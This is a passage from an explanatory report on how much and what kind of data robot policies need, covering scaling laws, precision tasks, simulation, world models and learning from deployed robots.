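Extra data helps only if the model has the capacity to learn from it. Generalist found that policies with a billion parameters stopped improving as pretraining went on, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. Xiaomi's robots succeeded in 61% of attempts with a two-billion-parameter model, 75% with five billion and 79% with ten billion, all pretrained on the same 20,000 hours of data. In Lin and colleagues' pouring test, a larger visual network raised the score from 0.66 to 0.90, but enlarging the part of the policy that produces the movements did not help. If performance levels off as data grows, the cause may therefore be a model that is too small rather than a limit of the task.

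The opposite problem is a large model with too little data. When Zheng and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 or 2,000 hours of video, the policies at first got better at predicting movements in new videos, but then levelled off or got worse as training continued. Xiaomi saw the same pattern with its two smallest samples. The policies had trained on the same recordings so many times that they were learning details of those recordings instead of general skills.

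A data-constrained scaling law describes this situation by giving repeated data less weight than new data. In a simple version, a second pass through $U$ hours of recordings is worth a fraction $r$ of the first, the third is worth $r$ times the second, and so on. The total value of all the passes is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) \le \frac{U}{1-r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.8, repeating the recordings can make them worth at most five times as many hours of new ones. Language model developers can usually avoid heavy repetition by adding more web text. A robot company with a few thousand hours of recordings has to choose between repeating them, paying for more, and mixing in other material.

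*Mind to Hand* (2025), a paper from the robot maker Astribot, describes Lumo-1, a policy trained on robot recordings and a great deal of other material. Lumo-1 starts as a vision-language model with seven billion parameters and trains on about 407 billion more tokens. That is more than GPT-3 was trained on, but much of the material contains no robot actions. The first stage uses pictures and text about planning and spatial reasoning. The second mixes these with recordings from several types of robot, and the third uses recordings from Astribot's own two-armed robot. In tests on physical robots, Lumo-1 did better than Physical Intelligence's π0 and a later version of it. Those policies also differ from Lumo-1 in design, so the comparison does not show how much the added pictures and text helped.

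### Tasks that demand precision

How much data a robot needs also depends on how precise its movements must be. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured this in a simulator, where they could change the required accuracy a millimetre at a time. In their main task, a robot arm inserts a square peg into a square hole. A program that knew the exact position of every object supplied the demonstrations. The team narrowed the gap between peg and hole and, at each gap size, measured how fast failures fell as demonstrations were added.

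For a fixed success rate, the number of demonstrations $N$ followed

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n,$$

where $P$ is the permitted gap in millimetres, $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is the limit of the whole system's precision. As $P$ approaches $c$, the fraction grows without bound, and $N$ grows much faster still. With the cameras and demonstrations of the main experiment, $c$ was 2.35 millimetres. The last column below comes from this formula, with logarithms to base 2, the base at which the paper's two sets of fitted constants agree.

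| Gap between peg and hole | Exponent $b$ | Data needed to halve failures | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times | about 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times | about 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times | about 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times | about 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times | about 29 million |

The paper lists 200 to 2,000 demonstrations as examples of its training sizes, so the larger totals are extrapolations and should not be taken literally. The large change in the exponent is better supported. With a 10-millimetre gap, more data helps the robot about as much as new objects helped Lin and colleagues' robots, but at 4 millimetres most of that benefit is gone. Stacking narrow blocks was harder still. When the blocks' base was 8 millimetres wide, the exponent was only 0.06, so halving the failures would take about 100,000 times as much data.

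Improving the system worked better than adding demonstrations. Removing the robot's wrist camera raised $c$ from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, while replacing the demonstrations lowered it from 2.35 to 1.27. The original demonstrator made small, cautious corrections at the entrance of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with a 5-millimetre gap. The replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the team kept only its successes. Xu and colleagues explain that the cautious demonstrations were ambiguous. Nearly the same image could be followed by another correction or by a push, and a policy that uses only current observations cannot determine which should come next.

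For a robot that loads a dishwasher, this suggests that a camera near the gripper and clean recordings of plates sliding into their slots could help more than thousands of extra hours of hesitant teleoperation. The result still needs testing on physical hardware, because the simulation didn't include problems like a worn finger or a slightly bent rack. Each combination of gap and data size had only one training run, and the success rates are somewhat too high because the team averaged the three best test results from each run.

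### Why a lower prediction error may not mean fewer failures

Much of the evidence for smooth scaling measures how accurately models predict movements rather than whether robots complete tasks. Prediction error is easier to measure because software can compare thousands of predictions with recordings, while testing task success occupies a robot and usually a person. But Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often did not correspond to performance on a real robot, and Xu and colleagues found that it did not always correspond to success in simulation.

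A low prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will succeed at a task, because the error is averaged over every moment of a recording, and most moments are easy. A policy can follow the recorded path to a mug almost perfectly and still close its fingers a fraction of a second too early. The error also doesn't measure how a policy handles the unfamiliar situations that its own mistakes create.

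Generalist's tests of different data suppliers show how hard it is to sum up a policy in one number. Pretraining on two kinds of recordings together gave a higher prediction error than pretraining on either alone, but it did better than either on a measure of how well a set of the policy's sampled actions agrees with the recorded action. The company thinks policies with this combination of results may be a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

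Zheng and colleagues found that prediction error closely tracked task completion. Their five policies had the same design and differed only in the amount of training video, and the measure may work best in such cases. Prediction error gives developers an easy way to check whether more of the same data is helping. It is a poor way to compare policies with different designs, and developers can't tell from a one-third drop in error how many more plates a robot will get into the rack.

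Few of these results can be checked independently. Lin and colleagues released their data, code and models, so other laboratories can repeat their analysis. Outsiders can't repeat Generalist's or Xiaomi's experiments without the companies' recordings, even if Xiaomi releases its model and code as promised. Generalist, Xiaomi and Nvidia benefit commercially if customers and investors believe that more data or more computing reliably produces better robots. Robotics also has no standard test for comparing results. Xiaomi counted complete successes in unfamiliar homes, Zheng and colleagues gave partial credit on familiar tasks, and Generalist chose its own sets of tasks.

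### How far a curve can be extended

Zheng and colleagues' formula for prediction error gives an error of zero at about three million hours of video, so it must fail at some point. The completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as the video grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, but forecasts beyond that can depend heavily on the choice of formula. If the score keeps rising by the same amount each time the hours of video double, it will reach 0.99 at about 155,000 hours, roughly what the data company Micro1 says it collects in a month. If the gap between the score and 1 shrinks as a power law instead, reaching 0.99 will take about 1.9 billion hours.

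Both formulas pass through the same first and last results, but their forecasts differ by a factor of about 12,000. Neither is well supported so far beyond the experiment's range, and the researchers decline to extrapolate. The experiment covers a little over one order of magnitude, while the gap between 20,000 hours and a billion is almost five. The typical experiment in Sartor and Thompson's survey also covers a little over one, and Lin and colleagues' curves cover one and a half.

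The kind of data may also change as a collection grows. The first thousand kitchens can all be different, but a company that needs a million hours may start recording the same workers in the same homes every week. The hours then increase much faster than the variety, and a curve fitted to the early, varied data will overestimate the gains from more hours. It could also underestimate them if developers find better training methods or use what they have learned to collect more useful recordings.

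### From 90% to 99.9% reliability

Raising a robot's success rate from 90% to 99.9% means reducing its failures from one in ten attempts to one in a thousand, a factor of 100. If the failure rate follows a power law, falling in proportion to $D^{-b}$ where $D$ is the amount of data, this takes $100^{1/b}$ times as much data.

| Exponent $b$ | Where it comes from | Data needed for 100 times fewer failures |
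|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | New objects, one task | 720 times |
| 0.30 | Xiaomi's household tasks | 4.6 million times |
| 0.22 | Median of Sartor and Thompson's curves | 1.6 billion times |
| 0.19 | Simulated peg with a 4 mm gap | 34 billion times |

Only the first row is something a company could plausibly achieve by collecting more of the same data, and even that assumes the curve holds far beyond 32 objects. In the studies that Sartor and Thompson examined, the best success rate averaged 67%, so researchers have little experience with the higher rates considered here.

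Differences in reliability matter more in long jobs. If a load has 20 dishes and the robot handles each one correctly 90% of the time, it completes only 12% of loads without a mistake. At 99% per dish it completes 82%, and at 99.9% it completes 98%. A family might tolerate a robot that makes a mistake in one load out of fifty, but probably not one that makes a mistake in seven out of eight.

The failures that remain at 90% success also tend to have different causes from earlier ones. At first a robot may fail because it cannot reliably grasp a plate, and almost any demonstration helps with that. Later it fails because two bowls have stuck together or a fork has slipped through the basket and blocks the spray arm. Another thousand ordinary loads may contain only a few such cases.

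Better-targeted data can reduce failures much more than the curves suggest. At $b=0.3$, adding 5% more data should reduce failures by about 1.5%. Kalashnikov and colleagues cut their robots' failures by over two-thirds with slightly less new data than that, probably in large part because the new grasps came from the current policy and so covered the mistakes it was still making.

Some of the improvement may come from sources other than data. Xu and colleagues point out that engineers have long achieved high precision with controllers based on a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, which need no demonstrations. A robot could use a learned policy to find the plate and bring it to the rack, then switch to such a controller for the last few millimetres. It could also check its work and try again. Three attempts that each succeed 90% of the time would bring the success rate to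 99.9% if they were independent, but in practice they are not, because whatever caused the first failure is usually still there. Retrying also doesn't help if the robot has broken a glass.

Even if a robot reached 99.9% success, showing it would take far more testing than these experiments provide. By the formula used earlier for rare breakages, the robot would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. Lin and colleagues gave each policy 40 trials, and a policy that succeeded in all of them could still fail once in every 14 attempts.

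## Can simulation, internet video or learned world models replace real interaction?

A simulator can produce every signal in a robot's recording, from camera images to motor commands, in any quantity, but it calculates them from approximate physics. Internet video supplies only images, mostly of people rather than robots. A *world model*, which learns to predict what will happen next from the current scene and an action, can show the outcome of movements that no robot has made, though its prediction may be wrong.

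### Training with randomised physics

A policy trained in a single simulated kitchen adapts to that simulation's errors. If the simulated plates are a little too easy to grip, the policy learns to hold plates too loosely, and a physical robot drops them. This loss of performance is called the *sim-to-real gap*. The usual remedy is to vary the simulation's friction, weights, lighting and other properties between attempts, so that the policy has to learn movements that work under all those conditions.

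Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe how OpenAI automated this for a five-fingered robot hand:

1. The team measured the physical hand and built a simulation to match. Training began with this version alone.
2. For each property $i$, such as friction or gravity, a program keeps a range from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$. Each attempt draws its own value at random from that range, $\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H)$.
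3. The policy practises in these varied simulations by reinforcement learning.
4. In some attempts, the program sets one property to the edge of its range and counts how many goals the policy reaches.
5. If the average count at that edge is high enough, the program widens the range by a fixed step. If the count is too low, it narrows the range.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, so the simulations become more varied as the policy improves.

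The program also added delays, sensor noise and random disturbances to stand in for effects the simulator did not model. The policy had a memory, and the team found signs that it used the first moments with a cube to infer how that hand and cube behaved, then adjusted its movements.

Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience on 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. It then solved a cube with the physical hand, although it had practised only in simulation.

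The team still needed the physical hand to get the simulation right. Some simulated finger joints bent differently from the real ones until the researchers added virtual tendons and pulleys. The simulated cube was also too hard to turn until they bevelled the edges of its pieces by about 1.4 millimetres. Existing software worked out the sequence of moves to solve the puzzle, so the policy only had to make the hand perform one quarter turn or flip at a time.

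OpenAI later closed its robotics team, but randomised simulation has become the standard way to teach robots to walk. Understanding AI reports that nearly every humanoid maker now uses it. The robot maker Figure says it gathered years of simulated walking in a few hours and ran the resulting policy on its physical robot. Skild, which develops robot foundation models, trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years. The policy could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed its legs in half. Both accounts come from the companies, though outsiders can easily observe walking robots.

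### Why handling objects is harder to simulate

A walking robot mostly touches the floor, and a simulator can score it continually by checking whether it is upright and moving forward. A robot loading a dishwasher touches many objects, and small errors in the simulated physics can change what happens to them.

A gripper with two fingers, each pressing on a plate with a force of 10 newtons, can hold the plate if it weighs no more than $2\mu \times 10$ newtons, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. If $\mu$ is 0.3, the gripper can hold about 610 grams, and if $\mu$ is 0.2, about 410 grams. It would therefore hold a 500-gram plate in the first case and drop it in the second. Training with both values would teach the policy to squeeze harder, which is fine for a dinner plate but may break a thin wine glass.

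Simulators also simplify contact to save computing time. MuJoCo, the physics engine that OpenAI used, lets solid shapes sink slightly into each other when pressed together. This makes little difference when a robot's foot presses on the floor, but it can matter when a robot pushes a plug into a socket with a fraction of a millimetre to spare.

Cloth and liquids can move in far more ways than the cube that Akkaya and colleagues simulated. The cube had 66 degrees of freedom, so 66 numbers described the position of all its parts. A towel modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 numbers, and the simulator must also work out where the towel touches itself as it folds. Water running off a plate can require even more numbers.

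Even a perfect simulator would not solve the problem of rare rewards. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a robot moving at random has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. It will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts. At ten seconds an attempt, it would succeed about four times in 13,000 years of practice. OpenAI avoided this by rewarding each movement that brought the cube closer to its next goal, with five extra points for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. As with the simulated hammer, people had to design these rewards by hand.

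### 5,704 hours from 94,200 simulated environments

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, avoided the reward problem by having a program demonstrate the tasks. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes how the program, which knows the exact position of every simulated object, produces a recording:

1. It chooses one of the simulated interiors, adds objects, and randomises the lighting, surface textures, friction, weights and camera positions.
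2. It takes a list of precomputed ways to grasp the object and removes those that would hit something or that the arm cannot reach.
3. It moves the arm through a fixed sequence, such as approach, grasp, lift and place, with small random errors added to the commands.
4. If the robot misses or drops the object, the program starts the sequence again. After more than three retries, it discards the recording.

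The random errors and retries help with the problem of compounding mistakes, because the recordings show how to recover from a bad movement.

The result was 1.7 million recordings totalling 5,704 hours. Producing them took about 6,500 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, so each chip generated slightly less than one hour of robot experience per hour of computing. The advantage is price. The team puts it at $2 to $5 per hour of data, and HSBC's estimate for Chinese teleoperation centres is 15 to 50 times as high.

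The team trained policies on these recordings, without any real robot data, and tested them on physical arms in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. In 120 attempts to move an object to a named place, the best policy succeeded 79.2% of the time. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded 39.2% of the time.

This is strong evidence that simulation can be enough for picking up and placing rigid objects, but weaker evidence that simulated data is better than real data. About 4,840 of the 5,704 hours showed the same type of arm practising this kind of task, while π0.5 learned a wider range of skills. The model's design also mattered. The team trained another policy on simulated data using the design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and it succeeded in 46.5% of attempts.

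Opening doors transferred less well. A policy trained only for this task opened 77.7% of doors in simulation. On a physical robot, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults disrupted the trials, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the simulator.

The team also varied the training data for a simpler task, picking up an object. Performance improved as demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000, but adding environments made little difference. This seems to conflict with the Tsinghua experiments, in which new places helped much more than extra demonstrations. However, each simulated environment has several rooms, so even the smallest set may have been varied enough. The team also ran only 30 physical trials per policy in these comparisons, too few to detect a modest gain.

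The researchers limited the study to rigid objects and hinged or sliding ones because, as Understanding AI quotes them, current simulators are accurate enough for these tasks. They did not attempt tasks that depend on simulating how cloth or rope bends or how liquids flow, or tight insertions such as putting a peg in a hole. A robot could therefore learn in simulation to pull out a dishwasher rack and put in a dry plate, but handling a wet dishcloth would still be hard to simulate.

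### What pictures and text can teach a robot

The Allen Institute's best policy also drew on knowledge from the vision-language model it was built on, which had already learned from pictures, video and text on a large scale. The policy did about equally well with object types that were in its robot training data and types that were not, and the team suggests the vision-language model may be the reason.

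Google's RT-2, a 2023 successor to RT-1, was an early example of this approach. Google took a model trained on web images and text and trained it further to produce robot actions. Such a model may recognise a strawberry and correctly interpret "put the fruit in the blue bowl" even if no robot demonstration includes a strawberry, but a picture does not show how hard to squeeze one. *ZimaBlue* (2026), a paper from Joy Future Academy, argues that these policies can often identify what to do but lack an explicit model of how a scene changes when the robot acts. They still have to learn that from robot recordings.

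The most thorough test of which extra data helps is *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, by Lin, Arora and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute. Co-training means training a policy on data from its own robot and from other sources. The team started with 523 hours of data from its own two-armed robot, 45 of them simulated. It then added different combinations of 1,150 hours from other robots, 2,271 hours of first-person video and 50 million examples that pair images with text. It trained 89 policies and ran 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 physical ones.

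| Added data | Effect in unfamiliar scenes and on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Pictures paired with text | Better |
| Written descriptions of the robot's own recordings | Better |
| Written descriptions of human video | Better |
| Recordings from other robots | Better |
| Movement codes inferred from human video | Better only when data from the robot itself was scarce |
| The robot's own movements, converted into discrete codes | No significant gain, and one version did worse on new tasks |

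None of the additions made a statistically significant difference on tasks that the policy had already practised. This suggests that more pictures of kitchens will not help much if a robot drops one plate in ten in a familiar kitchen. They are more likely to help it find the dish rack in a different kitchen or understand an unusual request.

In the Toyota study, human video helped when a vision-language model described it in words, but codes for the movements in the same footage stopped helping once there was enough robot data. The benefit seems to have come from the variety of objects, places and activities rather than from how people moved. However, the codes were coarse. Nvidia's EgoScale experiment tracked individual finger joints and found steady gains from more video, so the Toyota result does not rule out learning movement from people.

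The useful additions worked better together. A policy trained on all of them reached 72.6% success on new simulated tasks. The team then trained it on 200 demonstrations, or about five hours of robot data, for each of three long household jobs, such as putting away clean dishes. It completed 90.2% of the work on average. Policies without the added data often failed at precise steps, such as fitting a cap on a bottle or grasping a transparent cup. This suggests that broad data may help a robot learn fine movements later. But the policy had also trained on other robots' recordings, so the experiment does not show how much the pictures and text contributed.

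### Turning predicted video into actions

A vision-language model can say that a glass is near the edge of a table. A world model also has to predict that the glass will fall if the arm pushes it. Let $x_t$ be the current image and $a_t$ the robot's action. The world model estimates the next image,

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t).$$

Developers usually train the model on video first, then add actions from a smaller set of robot recordings. Three methods are in use for turning the model's predictions into movements.

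One use of a learned world model is to try out many actions inside it before the robot moves. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on more than one million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict a numerical summary of what was missing. Because it doesn't have to predict every pixel, the model can ignore details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. They then used under 62 hours of teleoperated recordings from DROID to teach a second network how a robot's movements change the scene.

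To choose a movement, the system works as follows:

1. A person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new position. The model converts this picture and the current camera view into numerical summaries, $z_g$ and $z$.
2. The planner draws many possible action sequences at random, and the model predicts where each would lead.
3. The planner scores each sequence $a_{1:T}$ by the distance between the predicted result and the goal,

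$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $s$ is the position of the gripper and $P$ is the prediction.

4. It draws new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats this several times.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

AlphaGo Zero looked ahead in a similar way, but used the exact rules of Go instead of learned predictions. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the system moved an arm to within 4 centimetres of the target. That accuracy is impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but too low for putting a plate in a dishwasher slot. The arms could also pick up and move objects, but a person had to supply two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. For a full dishwasher load, a person or another system would have to produce pictures of dozens of intermediate stages.

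A different method uses the world model to produce training data. *DreamGen* (2025) describes a video model, already trained on internet video, that learned how a particular humanoid moves from 2,884 recordings of it picking up and placing objects. The researchers then prompted the model to generate videos of the robot doing 14 things that were not in those recordings. A generated video contains no motor commands, so a further model has to infer the action that would lead from each frame to the next:

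$$\hat{a}_t = g(x_t, x_{t+1}).$$

A policy can imitate the resulting sequence of images and actions like any other demonstration. Training on 50 generated demonstrations per new behaviour, 700 in all, raised the average success rate from 11.2% to 43.2% without anyone teleoperating the robot through these behaviours. The robot still failed more often than it succeeded. A generated video can also look convincing while showing something physically impossible, such as a jug that moves before the fingers close on it.

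The third method is to train one system to predict the video and the actions together. *ZimaBlue* trains its system in stages, and its tests show what each kind of data adds. All four versions in the table below started from the same general-purpose video generator and were trained last on about 300 hours of DROID data, which comes from the type of arm used in the tests. The team tested them on 12 tasks, and the training data included no demonstrations of those tasks in the same setting. Four of the tasks included disturbances such as flashing lights or an unfamiliar tablecloth.

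| Data added before the final stage | Eight ordinary tasks | Four tasks with disturbances | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| 6,000 hours from several types of robot | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| The same, plus 60,000 hours of egocentric video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, plus 120,000 hours of egocentric video | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

The rise from 36.1% to 77.8% is too large to attribute to chance, even with only ten trials for most tasks. The benefit of increasing the video from 60,000 to 120,000 hours is less certain, because most of it comes from nine more successes in 40 trials with disturbances.

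The added footage was first-person video of people using their hands, so these results do not show that ordinary internet video can replace data collection. Some of the footage is proprietary, and some comes from cameras worn by factory workers. *ZimaBlue* warns that web video contains animation, special effects and edited cuts, which could weaken what a model learns about physics. The first-person video replaced some of the more expensive robot data, but someone still had to record it, and the system still used about 6,000 hours of robot data.

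World models also have to be fast enough to control a robot. The large version of this system took 450 milliseconds for each round of decisions, long enough for a dropped cup to fall about a metre. The team added a smaller network that reuses the large one's predictions and responds to new camera images, then used further shortcuts to reduce the delay to 33 milliseconds. Before those shortcuts, adding the smaller network raised the success rate from 63.9% to 77.8% with the same data. This gain of 14 percentage points is larger than the 11 points from doubling the video.

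Many of the remaining failures involved physical contact. The gripper knocked the object away, lost its hold or caught on the tablecloth. More video may help the robot anticipate such problems, but video does not record how a slipping object feels.

### Can variety make up for inaccurate physics?

Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Allen Institute study, told Understanding AI that his team had bet on overcoming the sim-to-real gap with "large amounts of diversity in simulation". Deepak Pathak, the head of Skild, similarly argues that a model that has learned to adapt to enough simulated environments and robot bodies will also adapt to real ones. Skild's four-legged robot with the shortened legs supports this for walking. Pathak has a stake in the argument because Skild sells such models, but the Allen Institute has released its data, models and code for others to test.

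The argument is convincing when real conditions fall within the range of the simulations. If a policy was trained with friction coefficients from 0.1 to 1, that range covers a real plate with a coefficient of 0.25. The argument is less convincing when the simulator leaves something out. Varying the friction and weight of a stiff sheet will not show a policy how a towel drapes over the edge of a basket. Random disturbances will not teach a robot to fold the towel either, though they can teach it to recover from an unexpected push.

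Most of the experts whom Understanding AI interviewed do not share Krishna and Pathak's optimism about simulation. *OXE-AugE*, a 2025 paper by Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, including Ken Goldberg, also describes the sim-to-real gap as a major challenge for handling objects. It uses simulation in a more limited way, to replace the robot in real recordings. The software removes the robot from each image, fills in the background and inserts a simulated robot of another type that follows the same gripper path. The objects still move as they did in reality, so the software does not have to simulate friction or cloth.

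With this method, the team turned part of the Open X-Embodiment collection into more than 4.4 million recordings with nine types of robot. Further training on these recordings improved the success rates of two existing policies by 24% to 45% on combinations of arm and gripper that were new to them. The method produces more training data from real recordings, but it cannot add a task that nobody has recorded.

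Some of the systems in this debate used no real robot recordings for training, while others needed thousands of hours:

| System | Main substitute | Real robot data | Result on physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube hand, Akkaya and colleagues | 13,000 simulated years | Measurements to build the simulator | Solved a cube, with the moves worked out by other software |
| *MolmoB0T* | 5,704 simulated hours | None | 79.2% success at moving objects |
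| V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues | Over 1 million hours of internet video | Under 62 hours | Within 4 cm of a target |
| *DreamGen* | 700 generated demonstrations | 2,884 recordings | 43.2% success at new behaviours |
| *ZimaBlue* | 120,000 hours of egocentric video | About 6,000 hours | 77.8% success in new settings |

The results are not comparable because each team chose its own tasks. The same competitor, π0.5, scored 39.2% in the Allen Institute's tests and 54.4% in Joy Future Academy's. But the table does show that the need for real robot data depends heavily on the task. A task can require none when a simulator is accurate enough and a program can demonstrate what to do.

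These systems did not have to deal with people, whose reactions are harder to simulate than friction. None of the tests showed the reliability a household would expect, since the best overall success rate among the broader policies was just under 80%. The Allen Institute team expects that dependable robots may need recordings from the places where they work, including their own failures and people's corrections. The team hopes simulation will supply the easy practice, so people can spend their time recording tasks that no program can yet demonstrate or simulate.

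## Can robots at work supply the data for their successors?

If a hotel pays for a robot to load its dishwashers, the robot's maker can record every load at little extra cost. The recordings would include things that a mock kitchen rarely has, such as bowls stuck together or a cook reaching across the rack. Robot companies hope to turn such work into a loop, often called a data flywheel:

1. Robots do paid work, and the company records their attempts.
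2. The next policy trains on the recordings, including the failures and any corrections people made.
3. The better policy can do more jobs, so customers pay for more robots.
4. The larger fleet records more attempts, and the loop repeats.

Understanding AI points out that the company with the best robots would also collect the best data, so an early lead could grow. But Deepak Pathak of Skild told the newsletter that there is a "chicken-and-egg problem". Robots must do some useful work before they can collect data on the job, and making them useful probably takes a fair amount of data. He concludes that companies first need a way to get data without deploying robots commercially.

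### Making robots useful with conventional engineering

Goldberg proposes starting with robots that need less data. He would combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", which divides a job into modules based on geometry and physics. For instance, engineers can calculate the joint angles that bring a gripper to a chosen point, so the robot need not learn this from demonstrations. They can also test, repair or replace each module separately.

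Thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but companies save little of their data, partly because most of the work is repetitive. Goldberg recommends beginning with jobs like driving and parcel sorting, in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings change little. Once a robot earns money at one job, its recordings can help it learn a related one. He expects models trained end to end to eventually outperform systems built from engineered modules, but he sees engineering as a way to get robots into paid work before the public and investors lose patience.

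These robots can start work before they are fully reliable if their mistakes do little damage. The package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, the company Goldberg co-founded, drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps out. A robot that broke a glass that often in a hotel kitchen would not be acceptable.

### What Ambi Robotics gained from its data

Ambi trained its first system in simulation, then put more than 80 sorting machines to work. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, in *PRIME-1*, report that the machines had recorded over 200,000 hours and more than a billion images by January 2025. The company pretrained a new model on 20 million of these images by having it reconstruct what one camera saw from another camera's picture. This needs no human labels. Ambi then trained the model for two parts of the sorting job:

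| Part of the job | Error compared with the previous best model | How long the previous model had been in use |
|---|---|---|
| Judging distances from a pair of images | 19% lower | over six months |
| Predicting whether a suction grasp will succeed | 16% lower | three months |

Both comparisons are against models that already worked well enough for paying customers. However, the company ran the tests itself, on stored images, and gives no figures for dropped packages. Pretraining on public image collections instead of Ambi's own raised the error in judging distances by 23%. This suggests that recordings from the job are valuable, although the collections may also have differed in size and quality.

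Ambi had used only about a tenth of its data for the two tasks. Satish and colleagues name cost and computing power as the current limits, so the company had more data than it could afford to use, at least for a single job.

### How a policy learns from its own attempts

A policy trained on its own recordings by plain imitation would copy its mistakes along with its successes. Physical Intelligence developed a method called RECAP to avoid this. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how it trained a policy of that name:

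1. The policy pretrains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations with many types of robot, then on demonstrations of the task it is to perform.
2. The robot attempts the task. In some attempts, an operator watches and takes control when something goes wrong. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network, the *value function*, learns to forecast from the camera images how many more steps the robot needs to finish. It gives a very low value to situations that tend to end in failure.
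4. Software compares the forecasts before and after each stretch of movement to judge whether the movement helped.
5. The policy trains on all the recordings, with each movement labelled "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label.
6. When the robot next works, it receives the positive label as an instruction, so it favours the kind of movement that helped before.

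Steps 2 to 6 can repeat. Each round starts from the pretrained model, because continuing from the latest version could let the policy drift.

The comparison in step 4 is the *advantage* of a movement. Let $r_k$ be the reward at step $k$, which is $-1$ while the robot is still working, and let $V(o_t)$ be the value function's forecast from observation $o_t$. Over $N$ steps, the advantage is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

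Suppose the value function predicts that a dishwasher robot needs 200 more steps, so $V(o_t)=-200$. (The real system rescales these numbers to suit the length of the task.) If, 50 steps later, it predicts 120 more, the advantage is $-50-120+200=30$, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If a plate slips during those 50 steps and the new prediction is 260, the advantage is $-110$. The software gives the positive label to movements whose advantage exceeds a threshold set for each task.

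With these labels, a policy can learn from the good parts of a failed attempt and avoid copying a clumsy grasp from a successful one. Amin and colleagues note that taking control to correct a robot disrupts its work, and that even experts correct it inconsistently and do little to improve its speed. Their method therefore adds the robot's own practice to DAgger, in which an expert corrects a policy's mistakes.

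The table gives the results of three experiments. The robot hours are upper limits, calculated as if every attempt had run to its time limit.

| Task | New attempts over two rounds | Robot hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts in 200 seconds | 600, without corrections | up to 33 | Over 90% success; 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assembling and stacking boxes in 600 seconds | 1,200 alone and 720 with an operator ready to step in | up to 320 | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; twice as many boxes per hour |
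| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up in 200 seconds | 1,200, without corrections | up to 67 | 97% success |

RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on two harder tasks, making a double espresso and folding button-up shirts. Physical Intelligence also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight, and had a robot fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

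A few hundred hours of practice is little compared with the pretraining data, so the loop can improve a robot quickly once it is nearly good enough. The method also mattered, since two other ways of learning from the same T-shirt recordings barely improved on the policy trained from demonstrations. But going from 90% to 99.9% success would mean halving the failure rate almost seven times, and the experiments do not show that further rounds would keep halving it. The results also come from the company itself, on tasks it chose.

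People still had to judge the attempts, reset the scene and supply corrections. The robot finds new movements only through chance variation in its actions, or when an operator shows it one. *ExToken* (2026) builds on RECAP and aims to make exploration more structured.

Another recent approach leaves the trained model unchanged. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) argue that retraining is a clumsy way to fix one mistake, because it can affect everything else the policy does, which then needs retesting. In their system, an AI agent saves successful behaviour as a reusable skill and writes notes on failures and how it recovered. The system succeeded in 99.9% of tasks on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and 92.4% on a version with added disturbances. They also propose, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that errors on related future tasks will fall towards a lower limit, following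 a power law in the amount of past experience the robot can still find and use.

### The precedent of self-driving cars

Tesla could collect driving data before its self-driving software was reliable because the car was still useful without it. Owners pay for the vehicle and supervise the software themselves. A household robot that can't do chores has no comparable use. Supervised driving grew from about 6 million miles in 2021 to 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* reports that the cumulative total had reached 18 billion by late November 2026 and was growing by a billion about every three weeks.

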